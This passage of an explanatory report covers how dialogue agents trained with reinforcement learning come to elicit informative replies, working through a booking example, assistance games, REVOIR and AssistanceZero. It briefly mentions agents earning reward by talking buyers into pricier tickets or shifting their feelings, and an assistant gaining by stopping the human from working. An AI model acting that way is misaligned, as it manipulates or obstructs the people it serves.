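# When reward depends on the other speaker: why agents trained in dialogue learn to elicit informative replies

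## A conversation as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task through trial and reward. The program, called the agent, acts, and its environment responds. A number called the reward measures how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A robot may receive a point for every empty can it collects, or a chess program a point for every game it wins. Researchers use the same method on programs that hold conversations. Today these are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

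When an agent is trained in conversation, its reward can depend partly on another speaker, the interlocutor, whose words it cannot choose. A booking assistant earns its reward when the customer ends up with the right ticket, but only the customer knows which ticket that is. A sales agent earns its reward when a buyer buys. To earn more, each agent must learn which of its own words bring out replies it can use. This claim holds only under certain rewards, and it covers behaviour as different as asking a customer for a travel date and talking him into a more expensive ticket.

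### Policy, turn and return

The usual framework comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. Training changes only the policy.

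*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) offers a convenient way to apply this to dialogue. A turn is one utterance by one speaker. The interlocutor's message at turn t is xₜ, and the agent's answer to it is aₜ. The state is everything said so far, sₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ). The agent picks aₜ according to π, the interlocutor answers with xₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁). The term xₜ₊₁ matters most for what follows, because it allows the reward for the agent's answer to depend on the other speaker's reply.

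The return is the total reward from a given turn to the end of the conversation, rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + ⋯. The agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the ways the conversation might go. Many authors multiply a reward k turns later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". There is little reason to discount in a conversation of a few turns, so a plain sum is enough.

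For questions about replies, the natural unit of action is a whole turn, although a language model produces it token by token and some researchers count each token as an action. While the agent is still writing, each token has a predictable result, because the new state is just the old text plus that token. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the uncertainty begins when the agent stops and someone else has to speak.

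### Imitation, next-turn reward, conversation-level reward

A language model can learn to converse without any reward, by imitating recorded dialogues. Training raises the probability the model gives to each next token, so the model learns to predict both speakers. Snell, Yang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that such a model contains both a policy for the agent and a model of how people answer. But the training objective doesn't depend on whether the task got done. A model that imitates booking clerks also learns their mistakes, and won't necessarily book any better than they did.

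Training from human preferences adds a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers and then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which response a contractor would prefer, and reinforcement learning tuned the language model towards high predicted scores. In this last step, each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score, so the model never receives a reply to its response.

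This is next-turn reward, which scores a single reply without considering the rest of the conversation. It can also be used with longer conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) reports that single-turn methods commonly treat everything before the final reply as one long prompt and optimise only that reply. The agent's earlier turns are then fixed context, so the agent gets no credit for how they drew out the user's later messages.

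A conversation-level reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out. In *CollabLLM*, a method for training assistants that work with a user over several turns, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) score a complete conversation against the user's goal by combining task success, a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, and a penalty for length. They also explain why replies that each score well can still produce a poor result. For example, if a user wants an engaging article, one reply might draft a decent introduction and another a decent conclusion that doesn't fit with it. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone would have done more for the article, though the question contains no article text.

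In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) have a rater, in their case an automated one, compare two finished conversations instead of two replies. They do this because a rater who sees only a chatbot's question and a rival answer can hardly tell which is better. Answering at once is usually right, but asking may be better if the chatbot lacks the information to answer well. Which is better depends on what the user replies and on what the chatbot does with the reply.

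Next-turn reward does not always discourage questions, since a rater may guess that a question will help and score it higher. But the score then depends on the rater's guess about the reply rather than on the reply itself, and if the guess is wrong, nothing later in the conversation corrects it. A conversation-level reward can also be given for a single turn. Wu and colleagues score each response by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging the results, which makes the score a conversation-level reward in the sense used here.

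### The interlocutor as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning divides the world into the agent and its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily in the environment. This rule puts even a robot's own motors there, so it certainly includes the other speaker in a conversation, such as a customer. The boundary depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. An agent that could predict a customer's every word would still have the customer in its environment, because it would not be choosing those words.

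In symbols, the reply is drawn from a probability distribution, xₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ). This distribution depends partly on the agent's words aₜ, so different words make different replies likely. If the agent asks a customer "train or plane?", the answer will probably name one of them, while "how can I help?" may get a long personal story. But the agent does not choose xₜ₊₁ itself, and even a well-made question sometimes gets a useless answer.

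A model working on a single response can generate its own training examples, since it writes every token in them. In a conversation, as Jiang and colleagues put it, the policy cannot produce the whole sequence alone. The other half often comes from a user simulator, a language model that plays the human. The method in *MIMESIS* (2026) keeps the simulator fixed while the agent trains against it. The agent reads the simulated user's words as part of the history, but the training loss (the quantity that training pushes down) leaves them out. Training therefore adjusts only what the agent writes, and the simulated user's words affect it through the situations they create and the rewards that follow.

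The formula simplifies by treating P as fixed, as if people always responded to the same words with the same probabilities. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) also describe the user as the part of the environment that produces the next state. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they note that language models playing users are quite predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An agent trained with simulated users may therefore face a different P when it talks to real people. A fixed P also cannot represent a person who changes tactics over many conversations with the same agent, because that person acts as a second player. The simplification does little harm for a single conversation with a stranger.

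### The hidden wish

So far the state has been the text of the conversation, but the task usually also depends on something nobody has said yet. In the flight-booking task that Snell and colleagues study, the agent can see a table of available flights but not which flight the customer wants. It earns 1 at the end for completing the task, which requires the right booking, and 0 otherwise, so its reward depends on a fact it cannot see. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. In this report, "hidden wish" means anything the other speaker wants or knows that the task depends on and the agent cannot see.

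The idea is older than language models. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2013), on spoken dialogue systems, treats the user's intention as a hidden part of the state, partly because such systems make speech recognition errors. In the more recent setting of Suh and colleagues, the simulated user receives a description of its goal, and so do the language models that judge the finished conversation. The assistant is rewarded for meeting that goal but receives only the conversation, so it has to infer the goal from what the user says.

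This is possible because the user's hidden wish affects both their replies and the agent's reward. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023) includes this in its formal model as one hidden parameter that affects both. The agent couldn't learn about the wish from the replies if it affected only the reward, and might learn a good deal about the user but have no use for it if the wish affected only the replies.

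Calling the wish z, one can write the agent's view of the next reply as an average over the wishes the user might have:

P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(z | sₜ) · P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, z), with the sum running over every possible z.

The factor P(z | sₜ) is the probability of each possible wish z given the conversation so far, and it shifts after every reply. Jiang and colleagues can take the history as the whole state because it contains all the evidence the agent has about z. The agent doesn't need to keep an explicit list of wishes and their probabilities, since a language model that reads the whole history can infer the wish implicitly.

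### Facts, actions and ratings

A hidden wish is only one reason why reward may depend on the interlocutor, and it helps to keep three apart.

The other speaker may hold facts that the agent needs for the task. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) includes Twenty Questions among the tasks it adapts for reinforcement learning. One player, the oracle, thinks of an object, and the agent tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The oracle's answers determine how soon the agent can guess correctly, but the object stays the same however the agent phrases its questions.

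An agent's reward sometimes depends on an action the other speaker takes. A seller, for example, earns its reward only when the buyer buys. In Jiang and colleagues' formulation, each customer message comes with a signal that indicates whether the desired outcome, such as a purchase, has occurred, and the reward stays at zero until it does. A reply may therefore bring about the rewarded outcome as well as give the agent evidence about how to act.

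The interlocutor may instead judge the result, in which case a user rates the conversation when it is over and training uses the rating as the reward. Wu and colleagues say that either user satisfaction or an outside measure such as accuracy can determine whether a conversation has reached its goal. It matters who judges. The contractors who gave ratings for Ouyang and colleagues had usually not written the prompts, and the researchers warn that they might understand a request differently from the person who wrote it. The model tuned on those ratings also had no conversation with the contractors, whereas a user who rates at the end has been listening to the agent throughout.

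In a real task, the same person may supply the facts, the action and the rating. The car buyer in a sales task of Abdulhai and colleagues has a budget and a type of car in mind, which the dealer could use, and also decides whether to buy. If a satisfaction survey followed the sale, the buyer would supply the rating too. An agent can then earn more reward by finding out what the buyer wants, or by changing what he does or how he feels about it afterwards, and the reward may not distinguish between the two.

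### The booking example

The example used throughout this report covers only the case where the other speaker knows something the agent doesn't. A user opens a conversation by asking for a ticket to another city. The user wants a train ticket with probability 0.6 and a flight with probability 0.4. The opening message doesn't indicate which, so the agent knows only these probabilities. Booking the right ticket earns a reward of 1, booking the wrong one earns 0, and either booking ends the conversation.

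The agent may also ask one question before it books. Asking reduces the reward by 0.1, whatever the answer, to account for the user's time and patience. Wu and colleagues similarly penalize the tokens that users read and write. With probability q, the reply reveals the user's wish. Otherwise, it reveals nothing ("whatever gets me there"), and the odds stay at 0.6 to 0.4. The value of q is near 1 for a plain question to an attentive user and near 0 for a muddled question.

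A policy in this example determines whether the agent books the train, books the flight or asks at the first turn, and which ticket it books after each possible reply. The return is the reward for the booking, minus 0.1 if the agent asked. The agent controls whether to ask and what to book. The user's wish is fixed before the conversation starts, and whether a question gets a usable answer depends on the user.

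## When asking pays better than answering

In the booking example, an agent that books straight away should book the train, which earns 0.6 on average. An agent that asks first pays 0.1. With probability q it then learns the user's wish and books the right ticket for certain, and otherwise it falls back on the train. Its expected return is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 + 0.4q.

Asking beats guessing when it earns more than 0.6, which happens when q is above 0.25. The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. Suppose "Anything I should know about your trip?" brings out the wish one time in five, so that q = 0.2. Asking it earns 0.58, slightly less than booking without asking. An agent that learned to ask but not how to word its questions could therefore do worse than one that never asked. Asking "Train or plane?", with q = 0.9, earns 0.86.

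The term 0.4q is the value of information, an idea from the decision theory of the 1960s. It measures how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after the reply rather than before it, leaving out the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right and c is the cost of a question, a reply that settles the matter raises the expected reward from p to 1. Asking pays when

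q(1 − p) > c.

### Five premises and where they fail

Booking is one instance of a more general argument:

1. The agent's reward depends on something it cannot see.
2. The interlocutor can reveal it.
3. What the interlocutor reveals depends on what the agent says.
4. The agent can still choose its action after the reply.
5. The expected gain is larger than the cost of asking.

When all five premises hold, the policy with the highest return draws information out of the other speaker. Nobody needs to add a bonus for asking, because the reward from better bookings already makes the questions worthwhile. Whether training finds that policy remains an open question, and each premise fails in some ordinary conversations.

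Asking doesn't help when the agent already knows what the user wants. If the user opens with "a train ticket, please", p is already 1 and a question only lowers the reward by 0.1. Asking also doesn't help when the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. If a strike has closed the airport, the agent will book the train whichever ticket the user would have preferred. A question is useful only when the agent is unsure which action is best, and it can be sure of that while still being very unsure what the user wants.

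The user may not know the answer either. A LessWrong post, *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, distinguishes people who are inexperienced, and could work out what they want given time, from people who are irresolute and will never be sure. Someone who has never taken a night train might be able to answer after seeing the timetable and the price. An irresolute user is harder to help, especially if he names a ticket anyway. Suppose his answer is right with probability r, whichever ticket he wants. An agent that asks and follows his answer earns r − 0.1, so asking is better than guessing only if r is above 0.7. If he is right two times in three, the agent should guess, even if he would answer confidently.

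A question is also wasted if the assistant would have learned the answer anyway. Suppose the user can exchange a wrong ticket, which lowers the reward by 0.1. Booking the train at once then gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.96. Asking even a perfect question first gives only 0.9, because the question lowers the reward for every user, while the exchange lowers it only for those who wanted a flight. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumes the conversation ends once the assistant has acted. That assumption ignores the user's ability to correct a mistake, so it often makes questions look better than they are.

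Information has no value to an agent that cannot use it. If an agent will book the train whatever the user replies, asking only lowers its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a general proof, which is easy to follow in the booking example. Let b be the agent's probability that the user wants the train. Booking the train earns b on average and booking the flight earns 1 − b, so the better choice earns the larger of the two. Plotted against b, the reward for the better choice forms a V with its lowest point at b = 0.5. A perfectly answered question moves b from 0.6 to 1 in six cases out of ten and to 0 in the other four. The average of b is still 0.6, as it must be if the agent updates its probabilities correctly, but the better choice now earns 1 in every case.

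The same reasoning holds with more wishes and more actions. The expected reward of any fixed action is linear in the agent's probabilities. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, and the average of a convex function over several points is never lower than its value at the average point (Jensen's inequality). So information that carries no penalty cannot lower the expected reward of an agent that then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If the agent is committed to one action, its expected reward is a single linear function, so the information leaves it unchanged on average.

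The proof assumes that a question changes only what the agent knows, not the available actions or their rewards. This assumption fails if the question annoys the user into leaving or changes what the user wants.

Even a good question can lower the agent's reward if the agent is already confident. Suppose a returning customer has chosen the train on nineteen of her last twenty trips. The agent is about 95% sure she wants it again, so the best possible answer adds 0.05 to its expected reward, half the 0.1 penalty for asking. Asking is worthwhile more often when mistakes are penalized more heavily. If a wrong ticket earned −1 instead of 0, guessing would earn 0.2 and asking would earn 0.1 + 0.8q, so asking would be better whenever q exceeded 0.125, rather than 0.25.

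### Why next-turn reward discourages questions

The whole benefit of a question, 0.4q, arrives one turn after the question. A reward that scores only the current reply therefore omits this benefit but still includes the downside of asking.

| What the agent does first | Next-turn reward | Return over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Books the train | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks the vague question (q = 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.58 |
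| Asks the specific question (q = 0.9) | −0.1 | 0.86 |

Training on the middle column teaches an agent to book without asking. It also doesn't reward the specific question more than the vague one, so even if an agent kept asking, the training would not help it ask better questions.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about standard training from human preferences in *AssistanceZero*, arguing that aiming for highly rated single responses discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions or hedging. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, similarly object that approval ratings tend to neglect the later effects of individual decisions. Both papers use these claims to motivate another method, and neither tests the claims themselves. There are at least two reasons to doubt that the problem is as bad in practice as in the table.

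A language model can learn to ask questions without reinforcement, because the text it imitates is full of them and developers can add transcripts of assistants who ask well. This explains why language models ask anything at all. But an imitator copies how often the people in the transcripts asked, and they were dealing with their own customers. If 95% of travellers in a town want the train, the clerks there are right not to ask. A model trained only to imitate those clerks will still not ask when it is used where the split is 60 to 40, and it will earn 0.6 when it could have earned 0.86 by asking.

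A model can also learn to ask questions without giving better answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to ask clarifying questions, using a copy of the model that could see the right answer as its teacher. On ambiguous factual questions, the tuned model asked two to three questions per conversation and scored about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, while the untuned model scored 0.49 without asking any. The researchers had adapted the tuning method from a different task, so it may work better elsewhere.

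The other doubt is that the rater may foresee, as noted earlier, that a question will help. If the rater scored "Train or plane?" at 0.86 as soon as the agent asked it, next-turn reward would match return. This scheme also has the advantage that the agent never optimises over what the user does later. But the rater has to judge correctly the odds of each wish, the chance of a usable reply, and what the agent will do with that reply. A rater who wrongly believes that the vague question works nine times in ten will also score it 0.86, and will train the agent to ask it even though its return is only 0.58.

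### Assistance games

The argument so far assumes that the user's answers have a fixed chance q of being useful. But a user who wants the right ticket has her own reasons to be informative. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that includes those reasons. Later authors mostly call it an assistance game.

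At the start, chance selects a state of the world and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, though both players know how likely each value was. At every step both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. In a conversation, the actions are utterances and θ is the hidden wish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, even though it includes no separate objective for teaching or learning, just as it includes no bonus for asking questions.

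Their example is a robot that helps a human make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If the human were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the robot assumes she is working alone, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate becomes 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own action but gains her about 4 on the robot's.

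So a person's best action with a helper can differ from their best action alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve such games with much less computation and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human chose actions that taught the robot her preferences, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and the human got more of what she wanted. The conversational equivalent is a user who answers "train, unless it takes more than four hours" when the agent only asked "train or plane?"

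How much a reply reveals depends on how the agent interprets it. Lazarski and Fisac show this with a human and a robot building a shape out of blocks, when the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the human wants. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. A robot trained by standard methods assumes that the human picks at random among the placements that suit her shape, so a block at the side is twice as likely under A as under B. Seeing one raises the robot's probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, and the robot keeps building B. A block on top would also lead it to build B, so a human who wants A can't get it with either placement.

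A robot that expects the human to choose informative moves does better with the same evidence. It can infer that a block at the side means A, because somebody who wanted B would have put the block on top, where it could not be misread. In the booking example, q therefore depends partly on the agent, since a user may have given a good answer that the agent failed to understand.

To train the robot, researchers usually fix the human's behaviour in advance, often with a simulated human, and look for the robot's best response. The game then becomes an ordinary partially observable problem in which the human is part of the environment, as in the earlier notation for replies. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with proving this equivalence.

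In a 2020 conference talk, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues also compared assistance with the more common approach of reward learning, in which a system first uses demonstrations or ratings to estimate what people want and then acts on the estimate. An agent in an assistance game learns and acts in the same episode. According to the LessWrong post on equivocal principals, this gives it an incentive to ask questions only as they become relevant, and to prefer plans that keep options open for later feedback. For example, a booking agent that asks everything in advance will ask every traveller about seats on the plane, while one that can wait will ask only the 40% who turn out to be flying.

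The framework makes the strong assumptions that the human knows θ and that θ stays the same. It is also hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn together what the human's actions mean. Over time, their algorithms earn about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. In their model, the human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant did. They show that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on the guarantees.

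### REVOIR: calculating whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the assistance game directly to conversation. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model calculate the value of information each time it must choose between asking and acting. The method involves no training, so it tests whether the calculation leads to good decisions but not whether an agent would learn to make them.

In the experiments on ambiguous factual questions, the model first lists five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. It then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it predicts how a user with each of the five meanings would answer, revises the weights, drafts a final response and estimates how good that response would be for that user. The value of asking is the average of these estimates minus a penalty for long messages. The model also drafts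 an immediate response and values it in the same way, adding the expected benefit of a correction if the user is able to make one. It asks only when asking has the higher value. The penalty applies only to messages over a word limit that the user sets, and it grows with length.

The test questions came from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries with a list of possible meanings for each. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one of those meanings in mind, and it also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in conversations that end with the assistant's answer. ReAct is a common prompting method in which a model alternates reasoning with actions and decides when to ask a question.

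| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Asking to reduce uncertainty, lowest limit | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Asking to reduce uncertainty, highest limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, vote over 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model that already has the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 |

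A model that has the reference answer and rephrases it scores only 0.619, so the room for improvement is about 0.12. REVOIR gains roughly a third of that with two questions and nearly half with five or six. The version that asks to reduce uncertainty works the same way but rates a question by its expected information gain, regardless of whether the answer improves the response. It asks up to nine questions and does no better than REVOIR with two. ReAct with a vote over 20 samples scores higher than any REVOIR setting but uses considerably more computation. On this model, REVOIR's advantage is that it gets most of the benefit with less effort from the user.

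The variant in which users can correct a wrong answer gives the clearest support for the underlying argument. As with the exchangeable ticket, an agent that weighs consequences should then ask less. REVOIR did ask less, and it was the only method whose total of questions and corrections fell, while all the others clarified more than before. Its uncertainty-reducing counterpart scored slightly higher at its best (0.58 against 0.57) but needed 6.9 clarifications, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

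More reasoning did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, the model asked very few questions and its answers improved little and unevenly. They think the model spent the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether it needed to know more. One would expect next-turn reward to produce this habit, but their experiment cannot show where it came from.

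In a second set of experiments, on a benchmark called ADAPT, an assistant prepares meals in a simulated household for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles appeared among its examples and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about six points below REVOIR. The examples probably account for much of REVOIR's advantage. Without them, it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the two groups, about the same as always asking, but with one-eleventh as many questions. This fairer comparison supports the narrower claim that most of the always-asking assistant's questions were unnecessary.

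All the users in these experiments were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it will undervalue a question whose answer is useless by itself but makes a second question possible, like asking which city someone is leaving from before asking which of its airports is closer.

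### AssistanceZero: training on a shared reward

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent in an assistance game, and their first attempt shows how far the policy that training finds can be from the best one. Their game takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human has a particular house in mind, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to both players' reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. Some of the work, such as digging a foundation, requires hardly any knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a lot.

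Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated human who imitated recorded players. The assistant learned to do practically nothing, building an average of 0.0% of the structure over 1,000 test houses. The researchers' explanation applies to any agent whose reward depends on someone else. The shared reward rose and fell with the human's actions, which the assistant could affect only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong and lost a point. The clearest pattern in this noise was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant stopped placing them.

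Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduced the noise and raised its share to 3.5%. Adding a training signal for placing the right blocks raised it to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the reward change is dangerous, because an assistant that earns points only for its own work may gain by preventing the human from working.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates finding out what the human wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. This kind of search requires estimates of what follows each move and how valuable the move is, and in an assistance game both depend on the human's hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next action from the history, and uses those predictions in its search. In the same test, the assistant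 built 27% of the house, and the simulated human placed or broke 158 blocks instead of the 200 needed when working alone.

The assistant also helped real people. Participants built the same house several times under different conditions and needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. The imitator's low score is only weak evidence that imitation is not enough, because the researchers had recorded just nine sessions of an expert assistant for it to learn from.

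The trained assistant learned to use the human's reactions. In one case it built the walls of a house too high, the human broke one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. This is like a user correcting a wrong booking, and it meets the premise that the agent can still act on a reply. But the assistant could not ask questions, because its only actions were moving, placing blocks and breaking them. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method could be applied to chat assistants. The actions would be messages, the hidden wish would be a written task description, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions, particularly when a task is too complex to describe in a message or two, but they did not train one.

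## How training credits the agent for another speaker's reply

The best policy in the booking example asks before it books. An agent in training has to learn this from individual conversations, where a good question sometimes gets a useless reply and a blind guess sometimes turns out right. AssistanceZero trained a network to predict the human's hidden plan. Most researchers who train language models in conversation use policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, without such a predictor. The agent holds a conversation and receives a return, and training makes the words it used more or less likely depending on that return.

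### The policy gradient for a conversation

Let θ stand for the agent's parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and write the policy as πθ. A conversation τ with n agent turns has the probability

p(τ) = P(x₁) · πθ(a₁ | s₁) · P(x₂ | s₁, a₁) · πθ(a₂ | s₂) · … · πθ(aₙ | sₙ) · P(xₙ₊₁ | sₙ, aₙ).

The agent supplies the factors πθ and the interlocutor supplies the factors P. If G(τ) is the return of the conversation, the expected return is J(θ) = Σ p(τ) G(τ), summed over every possible conversation. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The return of a given conversation is the same whichever policy produced it, so only p(τ) depends on θ:

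∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) G(τ).

Nobody can sum over every possible conversation. But the derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p can be replaced by p ∇log p. The sum then becomes an average over the conversations the agent actually has:

∇J = E[ G(τ) ∇log p(τ) ].

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum:

log p(τ) = log P(x₁) + Σ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The terms with P do not contain θ. Changing the agent's parameters changes what it says, but not how a customer would respond to the same words. The derivatives of these terms are therefore zero, which leaves

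∇J = E[ G(τ) · Σ ∇log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* derive this formula for general environments and call the resulting method REINFORCE. A hidden wish doesn't change the result, because the probability of each wish is another factor that doesn't depend on θ.

The other speaker's replies affect which conversations occur and how much reward each one receives. But estimating the gradient requires only the agent's own probabilities and the return, so an agent can learn to steer another speaker without an explicit model of that speaker.

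The booking example shows how. Suppose the agent asks "Train or plane?" with probability u and otherwise books the train, and let θ be the log-odds of asking. The derivative of the log probability is 1 − u when it asks and −u when it guesses. With returns of 0.86 and 0.6, the gradient is

u · 0.86 · (1 − u) − (1 − u) · 0.6 · u = 0.26 · u(1 − u).

This is positive, so training makes asking more likely. The user's preferences and habits of speech enter only through the two returns.

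The factor u(1 − u) makes an agent learn slowly about actions it rarely takes, and an agent that never asks will not learn that asking increases its reward. The gradient is 0.065 at u = 0.5 and about a twenty-fifth of that at u = 0.01.

The figure of 0.86 also holds only if the agent already acts on the answer. Suppose it follows a usable answer only a fraction f of the time and books the train the rest of the time. Asking then earns 0.5 + 0.36f, which is better than guessing only if f is above 0.28. Below that, the gradient is negative and training discourages a useful question. The agent has to learn to use replies before or while it learns to seek them.

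### Why the loss leaves out the interlocutor's words

A language model processes a conversation as one sequence of tokens, some from the agent and some from the user. The formula includes only the log probabilities of the agent's turns, so programmers exclude the rest with a mask, which has a 1 for every token the agent wrote and a 0 for every other token. The program multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by its entry in the mask.

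Without the mask, the program would still run, because the model can assign a probability to the user's words as well as its own. Suppose a customer answers "plane" and the booking succeeds. Training would then make the model more likely to produce "plane" in the customer's place, which has no effect on what real customers say. In imitation learning, a model can reasonably learn to predict both speakers, but here that would distort the gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns of the same error with search results and other tool outputs, and recommends that programs check the mask automatically.

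The agent still reads the masked words as part of the history, so a booking agent learns what to do after the customer says "plane" without learning to say it for the customer. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the database's output in the same way.

### Luck

The gradient formula averages over conversations, and any single one can be misleading. An agent that asks "Train or plane?" books the right ticket in 96 of 100 conversations, 90 because the reply is useful and 6 because it guesses correctly after a useless reply. It gets a reward of 0.9 in those 96 conversations and −0.1 in the other four. An agent that guesses at once gets 1 in 60 conversations and 0 in 40.

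The average gap in favour of asking is 0.26. But the difference between one conversation of each kind has a standard deviation of √(0.0384 + 0.24), or about 0.53, which is about twice the gap. With n conversations of each kind, the standard error of the average difference is 0.53/√n, so the gap reaches two standard errors when n is about 17.

Counting wins would favor the wrong policy even over many conversations. A lucky guess earns 1, more than any conversation with a question can earn, so guessing does better in about 62 of 100 random pairs. Asking is still the better policy because its margin is usually 0.9 when it wins and 0.1 when it loses.

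Smaller differences take far more than seventeen conversations to detect. If one wording of the question gets a usable reply 90% of the time and another 80%, their returns differ by 0.04, and detecting that gap to the same standard takes about 280 conversations with each wording. An agent can therefore learn fairly quickly that it should ask, but it learns much more slowly how best to phrase the question.

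Averaging works here because the agent chooses at random, given the conversation so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, proves with a small example that recorded conversations between other people may not allow the same inference. In a booking version of that example, a clerk questions half of his customers, choosing them by tone of voice, and always books the right ticket. The customers he questioned might otherwise have got the wrong ticket, in which case questions help. Or they might have got the right ticket anyway, while the others would have walked out if questioned, in which case questions do harm. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so someone who has only the transcripts cannot tell whether a question deserves credit or blame.

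With a simulated user, unlike a real customer, researchers can return to the moment before the question, keep the user's hidden wish the same, and try both asking and an alternative action many times. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the question's effect, relative to that alternative and for a specified way of continuing the conversation.

### GRPO: one score for the whole conversation

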